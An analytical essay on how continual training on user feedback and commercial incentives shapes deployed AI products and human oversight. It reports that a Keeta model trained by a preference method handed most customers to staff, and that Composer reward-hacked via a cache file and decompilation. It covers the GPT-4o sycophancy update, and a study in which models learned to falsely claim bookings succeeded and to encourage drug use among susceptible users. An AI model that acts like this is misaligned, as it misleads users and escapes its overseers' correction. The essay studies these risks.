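As of December 2025, no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, according to *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025). The working examples are narrower. Cursor's older product, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change. It handles over 400 million requests a day and completes a training cycle in an hour and a half to two hours, according to *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026). It came to show 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted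 28% more of those it did show. In 2021 the taxi company Lyft deployed an algorithm that matches riders with drivers and keeps learning from the results. The algorithm brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue.

A more recent case is Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta replaced GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model that had been answering its customers, with a smaller model of its own. The smaller model first trained on stored conversations, then took over part of the live service. A large model from outside the company inspects the smaller model's conversations around the clock and separates its mistakes from faults in the tools or written procedures. For each mistake, Keeta cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision and works out the correct decision. It then trains the smaller model to make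 the decision it would have made if it had known the correction in advance.

Keeta retrained its model over five rounds, and the share of cases that inspection judged bad fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, against 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Fully replacing GPT-5.4 cut the cost of serving each order by 70.5%. Keeta therefore had a strong commercial reason to keep retraining its model. Each new version still has to score at least as well as the deployed one, hold up in a live comparison with GPT-5.4, and get a person's approval. The figures are Keeta's own, but it also reported a failure. When it trained on the same repairs with an ordinary method that rewards preferred answers, the model started handing customers straight to human staff and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases.

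Developers of general-purpose models have so far mostly used customer data in batches. SpaceX bought Cursor in 2026 and trained its Grok 4.5 model partly on Cursor's data, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk handed Grok something no other AI company can get* (2026). Customers' work goes into a new release, which the developer can still freeze and test. By contrast, the research paper *CLaaS* (2026) proposes a service that collects an agent's live work, trains on it in the background and loads the new weights into the running system.

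Researchers disagree about how soon the largest models will keep training after release, and whether they need to. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, and Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who thinks that making existing systems bigger will achieve much the same result without such a solution. A model can already take in a great deal of text at once. If it could take in six months of a company's records whenever someone asked it a question, it might do an experienced employee's job while its weights stayed frozen, and it would be easier to control than a model that kept training.

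### Approval covers one checkpoint

A developer that produces a new checkpoint every five hours could release about 1,750 versions of a product in a year. If an outside body spent two weeks testing one version, the developer might release 67 newer ones in that time. The body's report would accurately describe the version it tested, but nobody would still be using that version.

Most of those 67 changes would be tiny, and a developer can run quick tests on each, as Cursor does. But small changes add up. Suppose a developer measures how reliably its product stays within its permissions, and accepts any update that lowers the score by no more than 0.1 points. Thirty days of five-hour cycles make 144 updates. If the changes are random, rises and falls mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about √144 × 0.1 = 1.2 points. If something in the reward pushes the score down every time,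 it can fall by 144 × 0.1 = 14.4 points even though every update passes. To detect this drift, a developer has to compare each checkpoint with the version that people originally approved, not just with the checkpoint before it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives an example of how steady pressure from users could change a product called CodeBot. When CodeBot refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals who need the code to test a system, and most of them are telling the truth. If training rewards satisfied users, CodeBot refuses a little less often after each such exchange, and after thousands of exchanges it may help people whom the original version would have turned away. This requires no attack, and most customers will prefer the new behaviour. CodeBot might also pick up dangerous skills from the security researchers who use it, or start behaving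 more cautiously in conversations that look like tests. Nobody has yet documented these scenarios in a product, but the first requires only a reward for satisfied users.

Oxford suggests that regulators could limit how far a model may move from its tested state before it needs retesting, and require a log of what it learned in use. Developers could also separate the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn. None of these proposals is ready to use. A limit on drift requires a way to measure how far the model has moved, and a small change in the weights can greatly change its behaviour.

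One advantage of continuous training for control is that a developer that can deploy a new checkpoint in five hours can deploy a correction just as quickly, or restore the previous day's version even sooner. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and by then an agent may have sent money or deleted files.

Continuous training also makes responsibility harder to trace. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes care to stop its model discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually trains it to discriminate. The agent has no means of seeing the change, and the developer, which could have seen it, no longer controls that copy. If every customer's copy learns separately, there will be at least as many models to audit as customers. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says that today's AI relies on fixed weights to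 build trust. He sees a problem for security and consistency if a model keeps learning, because it could behave differently for different users. If buyers share his concern, market pressure may slow continuous training in businesses that need predictable tools.

### How new training erases old training

A model stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights, so adjusting them for a new task can make the model worse at an old one. Researchers call severe cases of this catastrophic forgetting.

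A model with a single weight *w* shows how training can work correctly on a new task and still undo what the model learned on an old one. Suppose the error on the old task is *w*² and the error on the new one is (*w* − 1)². After training on the old task, *w* is 0 and the old error is 0. Further training that measures only the new error moves *w* to 1, which lowers the new error to 0 and raises the old one to 1.

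*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys three families of remedies. Rehearsal mixes old examples in with the new ones. In the example, an equal mix settles at *w* = 0.5, with an error of 0.25 on each task. Regularisation adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks. With a penalty of 3 × *w*², the weight settles at 0.25, with errors of about 0.06 on the old task and 0.56 on the new one. The third family freezes the old weights and adds new ones for the new task. This protects old skills best, but it makes the model bigger and can stop one task from helping with another. When both tasks share a single weight, as in the example, every gain on the new task increases the error on the old one. Large models have billions of weights, so they have more room for both tasks, but not always enough.

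A model's learned tendency to refuse dangerous requests is also stored in those weights. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how well it survives further training. They took three models of 4 to 8 billion weights, already trained to refuse harmful requests, and trained each on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. After each stage they tested how often the model complied with a standard set of harmful requests. Before this training, two of the models complied with 2.1% and 3.2% of them. The table shows the average compliance rate over all four stages.

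| Model | Ordinary training | Penalty for moving important weights | Bach and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 36.7% | 17.4% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 44.2% | 40.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 16.6% | 14.1% | 6.0% |

Nothing in the four datasets encouraged the models to help with anything harmful. The penalty in the middle column is an established method for reducing forgetting, but it made almost no difference on Llama.

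Bach and colleagues' own method trains on only a fifth of the examples. It calculates each example's gradient, which shows how strongly the example would change the model's weights, and keeps the examples whose gradient sizes are closest to the middle of the range. Examples with large gradients did the most damage. These tended to have very short answers where the model would normally have written a paragraph. Dropping them also protected other skills. Qwen3's mathematics score fell by only 2.5 points after the medical stage, compared with 32.5 under ordinary training.

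The results vary a lot between training stages, and even the best figures are several times worse than the original models'. The models were small, the data came from public collections instead of live users, and refusing harmful requests is only one part of control. But a developer that retrains its product on ordinary work has to assume that safety training will wear off without steps to preserve it.

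Those steps cost money, since the selection method adds 51% to the computing needed. Keeping only the examples with the weakest push preserved refusals even better but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Bach and colleagues recommend it only where safety is critical. A developer whose customers compare products on task performance has a reason to choose the other setting.

Training a model in new skills can weaken its safety training, and safety training can make it worse at general tasks. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address the second problem by identifying the directions in which changing the weights would affect general ability, and removing that part from each safety update. On one 7-billion-weight model, this raised the average gain across their safety and ability tests from 34% to 43%. A developer could in principle use the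 same idea to protect safety training while its product learns new skills, although the mathematics holds only for small steps and the developer would have to recalculate the protected directions as the weights change.

### Frozen systems go out of date

Behdin and colleagues argue that freezing a model is less safe than it appears. They accept it for completely solved problems, such as draughts, where further learning couldn't help. But most products work in a world that changes. A recommendation system's suggestions alter its users' tastes, machines wear out, markets shift, companies and lawmakers change what they want from a system, and situations come up that nobody foresaw in training. They demonstrate the effect of such change with a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A controller with fixed weights eventually fails as the friction grows, while one that keeps learning maintains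 its performance.

Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used five years of Bosch records, covering 25 product configurations, to predict when machines would need maintenance. Methods that learned each new configuration while retaining what they had learned about the old ones reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives.

Behdin and colleagues argue that even a thorough test of a fixed system before release goes out of date, along with the system itself. A fixed system either gets worse unnoticed or needs people to step in, and they regard both as safety risks. New safety rules also arrive regularly, and a system that keeps learning could adapt to them without a complete retraining. Behdin and colleagues recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version that can take over if the learning system behaves unexpectedly. Lyft's engineers,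 who admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", switched back and forth between the old and new systems in live service before they relied on the new one.

They are right that the weights will sometimes have to change, but that doesn't mean nobody should approve the changes. They accept that periodic retraining by people is also a form of continual learning, but they prefer a system that decides for itself when and how to update, because waiting for people limits it to what people know. This is the main disagreement about control, because a system that chooses its own updates also chooses when to depart from the version that people tested. Keeta's arrangement keeps most of the benefit of learning and leaves the choice of updates with a person. Keeta also doesn't need to retrain its model each time a refund policy changes, because the text the model reads before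 it answers includes the current policy.

The argument covers only systems with a trustworthy measure of success, as Behdin and colleagues say. Lyft can count completed rides, and Bosch knows whether a machine broke down. It is much harder to measure whether an agent has done good work and stayed within its authority.

### Is the data unlimited?

Each kind of training data has its own limit, so even millions of users don't give a product unlimited data or guarantee that all its mistakes will be corrected.

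The supply of human-written text is finite and grows only as fast as people write. Some of it is private or confidential, and Chen and colleagues note that privacy law keeps such text out of training altogether. Any collection of text also goes out of date as new events happen.

Developers can generate more training tasks. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one type of task, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to write it again. The program's existing tests show whether it succeeded. Developers can create almost any number of these tasks, but only a limited number are useful. Reinforcement learning compares successful attempts with failed ones, and if a model passes a task 99 times in 100, another hundred attempts will provide only about one failure to learn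 from. Composer came to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor had to keep finding and creating harder ones during the training run.

The harder tasks also led to new reward hacking. In one task, Composer found a leftover cache file and recovered from it part of the code it was supposed to write. In another, it decompiled a finished program to reconstruct the missing piece. Cursor detected both with AI monitoring tools.

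Other skills are hard to turn into tasks at all. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel asks why AI has improved more slowly at using a computer than at programming, although checking whether someone has ordered the right item from a shop is easy. He answers that a task must also be easy to repeat. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of the same program and let them all try to repair it, but Amazon will block a thousand agents sent through its checkout. The developer could build a copy of the shop, but so far that has taken a lot of labour. A developer can't copy a court case or the building of a company, because the result may take years and nobody can rerun those years with one decision changed.

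Patel concludes that AI will have to learn such skills on the job. The leading developers use somewhere between 30% and 50% of their computing power to serve customers, and he calls it a waste that they don't train their models on the experience gained in use. His argument is a good reason to expect more continuous training, but it also implies that data will be scarcest for the most important decisions, which are rare and slow to show their results.

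Interactions with users are plentiful by comparison, but they also have limits. Cursor's method needs data from the current checkpoint, so it can't combine last month's billions of tokens with this month's. Composer's users currently react within an hour or so, and Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but more informative as agents take on longer jobs. Many reactions don't justify a lasting change to the model. A user who asks for a shorter answer may want it shorter this time or always, and *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) warns that some replies give no reliable basis for changing a model at all. Rare failures also hardly appear in the data. If an agent oversteps its authority once in a million sessions, a batch of 100,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of containing no example.

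### More data and a wrong target

Even unlimited data would correct only one of the two kinds of error in training. Sampling error arises because any batch of examples is an imperfect sample of the situations a product meets, and it shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. The other kind comes from the reward. If the reward favours the wrong behaviour in a share *b* of cases, the total error is about

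*b* + 1/√*n*

and the first part doesn't depend on *n*.

| Examples | Reward wrong in 10% of cases | Reward wrong in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11% | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.1% | 5.1% |
| 100,000,000 | 10.01% | 5.01% |

If the reward is wrong in 10% of cases, increasing the number of examples from 10,000 to a million lowers the error by 0.9 percentage points. Halving the mistakes in the reward lowers it by 5 points with no extra examples. In Tsoy's model, the reward is right for every example, and more safety data always reduces the cost of accidents.

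The calculation assumes that the reward is wrong in a consistent way. If users pressed the wrong button at random one time in ten, correct ratings would still outnumber wrong ones nine to one, and more data would make the correct lesson clearer. If users instead regularly approve code that runs well but has a hidden security flaw, every extra example strengthens the same wrong lesson.

The 10% may also grow, because training makes a behaviour more common whenever the reward overrates it. Suppose a shortcut that earns full marks appears in 2% of a model's attempts, and each update raises its odds by a tenth. After 50 updates, or about ten and a half days at one update every five hours, it appears in about 70% of attempts.

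*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) ran a small version of such a loop for up to a simulated year. Very small language models attempted 30 tasks a day, mostly purchases in a simulated online shop, and trained each night on the attempts that a judge accepted as good. Some judges knew the true outcome, while others had only the model's assessment of its own work or what the simulated customer said afterwards.

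Models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. One judge that read customers' reactions mistook polite resignation for satisfaction, and three of the five models that relied on it collapsed after learning from those mistakes on the first night. Across 97 two-week runs, models tended to end up worse when failed attempts made up a larger share of their lessons (a correlation of −0.81). The number of lessons was less closely related to the results, but it still mattered over longer periods. A more careful judge accepted few bad lessons but also few lessons overall, and by day 60 its models were no better than those that judged their own work.

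In another set of tasks, the customer could read the conversation but couldn't check the company's records to see whether the agent had done what it promised. Although the judge interpreted these customers' reactions correctly, 80% of the lessons it accepted came from tasks the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it for.

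## What training on user feedback teaches an AI

A customer's approval is a poor reward signal when she can't see what an agent has done, and it can mislead even when she sees everything. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her job and put her savings into a café. An enthusiastic answer would please her immediately, but a year later she might wish the chatbot had asked about the rent. The developer might earn the most from an answer that keeps her chatting for an hour while she sees an advertisement for a business loan.

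A commercial reward signal can track momentary approval (what users click on or rate highly at the time), considered approval (what they would endorse on reflection) or revenue. For much ordinary work, the three agree. A programmer whose bug disappears is happy that afternoon and a month later, and she renews her subscription. Where they differ, developers have a practical reason to train on momentary approval or revenue. Ordinary use generates clicks and ratings, and companies already track revenue, but measuring considered approval requires surveys or a long wait.

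### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through overly flattering or agreeable answers. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its fuller second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

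OpenAI combines many reward signals in training, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

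Suppose the main training signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the frank answer scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The frank answer scores higher as long as *w* is below one third. Starting from *w* = 0, two changes that each add 0.2 do no visible harm when tested separately, but together they raise *w* to 0.4, and training starts to favour flattery.

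OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. The update did well on standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. The A/B test was badly suited to catching sycophancy, since it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped to cause it.

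OpenAI released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had decided the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give long-term satisfaction more weight, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good.

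Supporters of the market argument can point out that OpenAI withdrew a bad product within days, but it had also launched the product because customers approved of it. The company thanked people who had spoken up, though neither account mentions any customers leaving. The flattery was crude enough for people to notice, and a milder version might have lasted longer.

### When a few users are easy to mislead

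Five months before OpenAI's first account, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains repeatedly on users' ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama 3, an 8-billion-weight model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to simulated users, played mostly by another copy of Llama 3, who rated each conversation good or bad. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, let it talk to more users, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

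They set up about 128,000 different opening situations of four kinds, in which the users rewarded the wrong behaviour.

| Situation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
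| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the dangers |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles. In the booking case, the user couldn't see the failed tool call, so a false claim of success earned a good rating. Ratings are also one way users correct a product, so a model that earns good ratings by misleading people makes that correction less effective.

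Most people who talk to a chatbot about drugs would probably not reward it for encouraging them. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users susceptible, giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result was the same when the susceptible users weren't described as gullible, as long as something in the conversation distinguished them.

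A small share of susceptible users is enough because the model can respond to them differently. Its average reward is 0.98 × *R*₁ + 0.02 × *R*₂, where *R*₁ is the average rating from ordinary users and *R*₂ the average from susceptible ones. If the model had to give everyone the same answer, encouraging drug use would please 2% of users and put off the other 98%. Once it can tell the groups apart, it can raise *R*₂ without lowering *R*₁. In a product with 500 million weekly users, 2% would be 10 million people.

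The usual precautions helped less than the researchers had expected. Mixing in standard safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats. It did improve the model's scores on public safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. It might ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

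Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained therapy model scored the same as the original. When the researchers let the models write out their reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user. Anyone reading it would have concluded that the model was trying to help but had terrible judgement. However, written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

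These were small models from 2024, and the effect also appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion weights. A much more capable model might be better at recognising vulnerable people or at refusing to exploit them. The users were also simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some situations were unrealistic. They cite a 2024 study by Wen and others in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead their raters about factual and coding questions. The GPT-4o update later showed that ratings from real users can help push a widely used product towards flattery, though OpenAI didn't report that the model targeted particular people.

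### Feeds that learn from behaviour

Chatbot developers are fairly new to training on user feedback, but social media companies have long used their users' behavior to train the systems that choose posts. Researchers can't easily trace a teenager's unhappiness to one app, but they can compare the posts in a feed with what its users say they want.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) did this for Twitter, now called X. Twitter's ranking system predicted whether a user would respond to a tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying to it or lingering on it for two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the system would have shown, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person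 followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without having seen the system's ranking.

The table shows how the system's choices differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations (0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
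| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see tweets like these | +0.06 |
| The same question, for political tweets only | −0.18 |

So the ranking gave users slightly more of what they said they wanted overall, but less of what they wanted on politics. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking on. A system trained on behaviour can therefore succeed commercially while showing users political tweets they would rather not see.

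Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by what each participant said they wanted. This reduced anger and partisan content, mostly because people saw fewer tweets from their opponents and less hostility towards their own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Following what users say they want may therefore serve them better than following their clicks, but it doesn't necessarily serve the public.

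The audit covered only two weeks, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It doesn't prove that the feed changed anyone's politics. Milli and colleagues note that an experiment of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram found that ranking had no significant effect on people's hostility towards political opponents.

### Advertising in chatbots

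Feeds earn most of their money from advertisers, and ChatGPT began earning money from them too in February 2026. OpenAI shows ads to users of the free version and of Go, its cheaper subscription. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised ad revenue, the amount ads would earn in a year at the recent rate, at $1 billion by the end of August. The American pilot had passed $100 million within six weeks, according to The Standard's *OpenAI's ad business hits US$1 billion annualized revenue run rate*.

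In early December, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said ChatGPT ads had reached an annualized run rate of $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). She extrapolated that figure from a single day, the online shopping peak of Cyber Monday, as the Taiwanese report *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？* (聯合新聞網) points out. The same report puts the number of advertisers at more than 100,000, in about 90 countries.

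In August, ads made up about 2.5% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. But in April the company had told investors to expect $100 billion a year from ads by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). OpenAI has about a billion weekly users, so its annualised ad revenue in August was roughly $1 per user, and it would have to reach $100 per user to meet the forecast unless the number of users grows.

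OpenAI says it labels ads clearly, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and doesn't let them influence those answers, and that advertisers can't see private conversations (Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*). If it keeps these promises, a lender can't pay to have the chatbot recommend its loan to the would-be café owner. But a developer could keep all of them and still train its model to prolong conversations or steer them towards shopping, which would create more space for ads. Nothing in OpenAI's announcements suggests that it does this. The risk is that the incentive to do it grows with ad revenue, and that users would find it hard to notice.

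Advertisers, by contrast, measure what they get. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that shortly before the August announcement, advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that ChatGPT ads weren't performing. OpenAI replied with examples such as an online shop whose ads brought in sales worth three times their cost, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. Here the market works much as its defenders describe, but the buyer who checks the product and can spend the money elsewhere is the advertiser, not the user.

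Regulators have begun to respond. On the day of the August announcement, the European Union brought ChatGPT under the stricter duties of its Digital Services Act. ChatGPT was the first chatbot to receive that status, and OpenAI had four months to comply. According to Mint, the Act requires the company to identify and reduce risks, including those to children, elections and users' mental well-being.

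### Do users leave, and do businesses check?

Defenders of the market argument can reply that people eventually tire of flattery and leave a product that has manipulated them. A developer that thinks ahead should therefore train for lasting satisfaction rather than momentary approval, as OpenAI said it would after withdrawing the update. Friar said in December that investors ask her about trust before they ask how OpenAI will earn money from its users. Rivals can also compete on trust. Anthropic, which keeps Claude free of ads, attacked OpenAI's decision in its first Super Bowl campaign.

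This reply works best for faults that get in users' way, such as Composer's habit of asking questions instead of editing code, but flattery improves ratings. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model misled the same people who rated it well, so they would have had little reason to leave. Twitter's ranking kept people on the site longer even though it showed them political tweets they valued less.

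Business buyers are in a better position because they can compare an agent's claims with their own records. A travel company that deployed the booking agent would soon find customers who had no ticket, even though they had rated the conversation highly. The company would have more trouble detecting an agent that talked people out of travelling, because its records show no failed order when a customer never books.

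Deployers also measure what matters to them. If a shop judges its agent by how little it refunds, an agent that talks customers out of valid claims will score very well. Careful measurement by businesses can therefore correct for training on users' momentary approval without helping those users much.

### Several biased advisers

A different reply doesn't depend on any developer having good intentions. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask when a user can do as well with several biased AI advisers as with one that shares her aims.

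Their example is a doctor who asks AI models which drug to prescribe. Suppose two drug companies each supply one. Both models value the patient's health, but each adds 0.2 to the value of its own company's drug and subtracts 0.2 from its competitor's. Neither gives impartial advice, yet the biases cancel out, and the average of the two models' aims is exactly the doctor's. Collina and colleagues call a market aligned if some weighted combination of the providers' aims comes close to the user's:

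| *w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u* | ≤ *ε*

Here *u* is the value of an outcome to the user on a scale from 0 to 1, *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are its values to the *k* providers, the weights *w* can't be negative, and *c* is a constant. *ε* is the largest gap over every action and every possible state of the world. The user doesn't have to know the weights. In the doctor's case, *ε* is 0.

In one version of the model, each provider commits to a way of answering, and the user tries them all and picks the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its approach alone, she does at most 2*ε* worse than she would with a perfectly aligned adviser. The argument goes like this:

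1. Suppose she does worse than that. Any provider could then win her over by answering as an aligned adviser would.
2. No provider does so, which means that each likes the present outcome at least as much as the one that aligned advice would produce.
3. A weighted combination of the providers' aims is within *ε* of her own.
4. The present outcome must therefore be nearly as good for her as well, with an error of at most *ε* for each of the two outcomes. This contradicts the first step.

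A user who consults every provider before each decision gets a similar guarantee if a single aligned adviser could lead her to the best available action. Under exact market alignment, she then finds that action in every equilibrium. A less calculating user, who reports her honest estimates and tends to choose the better option, can also come close to the best result. For her, the providers' information must be useful even without her own, and the bound includes further terms for her errors.

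The researchers tested whether a combination of biased models can match one person's aims. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 100 differently worded instructions, each meant to capture the same outlook, and had it judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted combination of these versions had about 52% less error than the best single version. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was about 75%. A simple average did worse than the best single version on films, so the choice of weights matters. In small simulated markets with up to six providers, the user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and adding a second provider usually helped a lot. These experiments support the idea, but rewording one instruction 100 times may not produce the differences found among competing companies.

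### When competition doesn't help

The guarantee weakens when all providers have the same bias. Suppose a student who can't judge without advice asks whether to write an essay herself, which would be worth 0.7 to her, or let an AI write it, which would be worth 0.6. If every provider adds 0.2 to the AI option because it wants people to use AI more, each values that option at 0.8, and none gains by telling her the truth. With the best choice of *c*, *ε* is 0.1, so the theorem guarantees only that she loses no more than 0.2.

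Training on user feedback could create a shared bias of this kind. Collina and colleagues show that if each provider tries to match the user's wishes and errs at random, the errors cancel out in a large enough market. With 10 possible actions and 10 states of the world, their formula needs at least 415 providers to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the providers' average is within 0.1 of the user's wishes. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the market for leading models has only a handful. And if all of them train on thumbs-up ratings, their errors won't be independent, because they will all lean towards flattery.

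Providers also have to take account of each other. Collina and colleagues imagine a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, in a court where two-thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer acts as though the other weren't there, the prosecutor does best by revealing nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer says that all the innocent defendants and half the guilty ones are innocent. Anyone the defence calls innocent is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge in the example acquits when the chances are even. She gets one verdict in three wrong, the same as if she had ignored both lawyers and convicted everyone.

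The theorem also assumes that the user knows what is good for her and can tell which adviser provides it. If she chooses the adviser that pleases her in the moment, competition leads her to the one that flatters her best. Providers must also commit to fixed behaviour, which Collina and colleagues compare to releasing a model with frozen weights. They expect agents that change over time to need a different theory. With continuous training, a user's comparison of several products would soon be out of date.

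*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the approach to many users with different aims. Its stronger condition requires each provider's aims to be roughly a weighted sum of its users' aims, with every user having some weight in at least one provider's sum. These sums don't include the aims of people who don't use the product.

### Which master each signal serves

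The list of four possible masters (the user, deployer, developer and public) leaves out advertisers, but a product that depends on ad revenue has to satisfy them too.

| Case | Who gets what they want |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | The user, at the moment of rating |
| Booking agent trained on ratings | Nobody for long: the user has no ticket and the deployer no sale |
| Twitter's ranking | The developer, which gets more of the user's time |
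| Ads in ChatGPT | The developer and advertisers, while users get a free or cheaper service |
| Agent judged by a business's own records | The deployer |
| Competing advisers | The user, if their biases cancel out and she can judge the results |

None of the reward signals in these cases measures harm to people outside the conversation, so training on them serves the public only where its interests happen to match someone else's. A developer that wants its product to avoid such harm has to add another signal, because its customers' behaviour doesn't provide one.

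## Why buyers pay for AI that needs less supervision

A buyer who doesn't trust an AI system to avoid harm can have a person check its work before it takes effect. The check gives someone a chance to stop the system, which is part of human control. But the buyer has to pay the checker and wait for the check to finish, so buyers have a reason to pay more for a system that doesn't need checking.

### When a human check pays for itself

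Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay invoices. A clerk can check a payment for $5, and a wrong payment costs the company $200. If the clerk catches every error, the check pays for itself when

*q* × $200 > $5

where *q* is the share of payments the agent gets wrong. The break-even point is 2.5%. At an error rate of 4%, each $5 check saves $8 on average. At 1% it saves only $2, and the company does better to stop checking.

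The calculation counts only the company's losses. Suppose a wrong payment also costs a small supplier $2,000 because it can't pay its own staff on time. Counting both losses, the check is worthwhile whenever the agent gets more than 0.23% of payments wrong. At error rates between 0.23% and 2.5%, the company saves money by dropping the check, but the suppliers lose more than the company saves. At an error rate of 1%, dropping it for a million payments saves the company $3 million and costs the suppliers $20 million. Liability can close this gap if the suppliers can sue and win.

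Clerks also miss errors. If a clerk catches only a share *d* of the errors, the check saves more than it costs when *q* × *d* × $200 > $5. A clerk who catches half the errors is worth paying only if the error rate *q* is above 5%. And *d* may fall as the agent improves, because people struggle to stay alert for a mistake that turns up once a week.

The time a person takes to check an agent's work can matter more to buyers than that person's wages. If the agent takes 10 minutes to do a job and a person takes another 10 to check it, dropping the check doubles the speed. If a better agent needs only 1 minute, dropping the check cuts the total from 11 minutes to 1, which makes the work 11 times as fast. As agents get faster, waiting for a person slows the work by a larger factor.

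### Advisers and agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* uses this effect, which engineers call Amdahl's law, to argue that AI systems that only advise will lose to systems that act. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested building "tool" AI for safety. A tool AI works out the best action and explains it but leaves the decision to a person, much as Google Maps suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought developers could build most systems this way because working out an action and carrying it out are separate steps.

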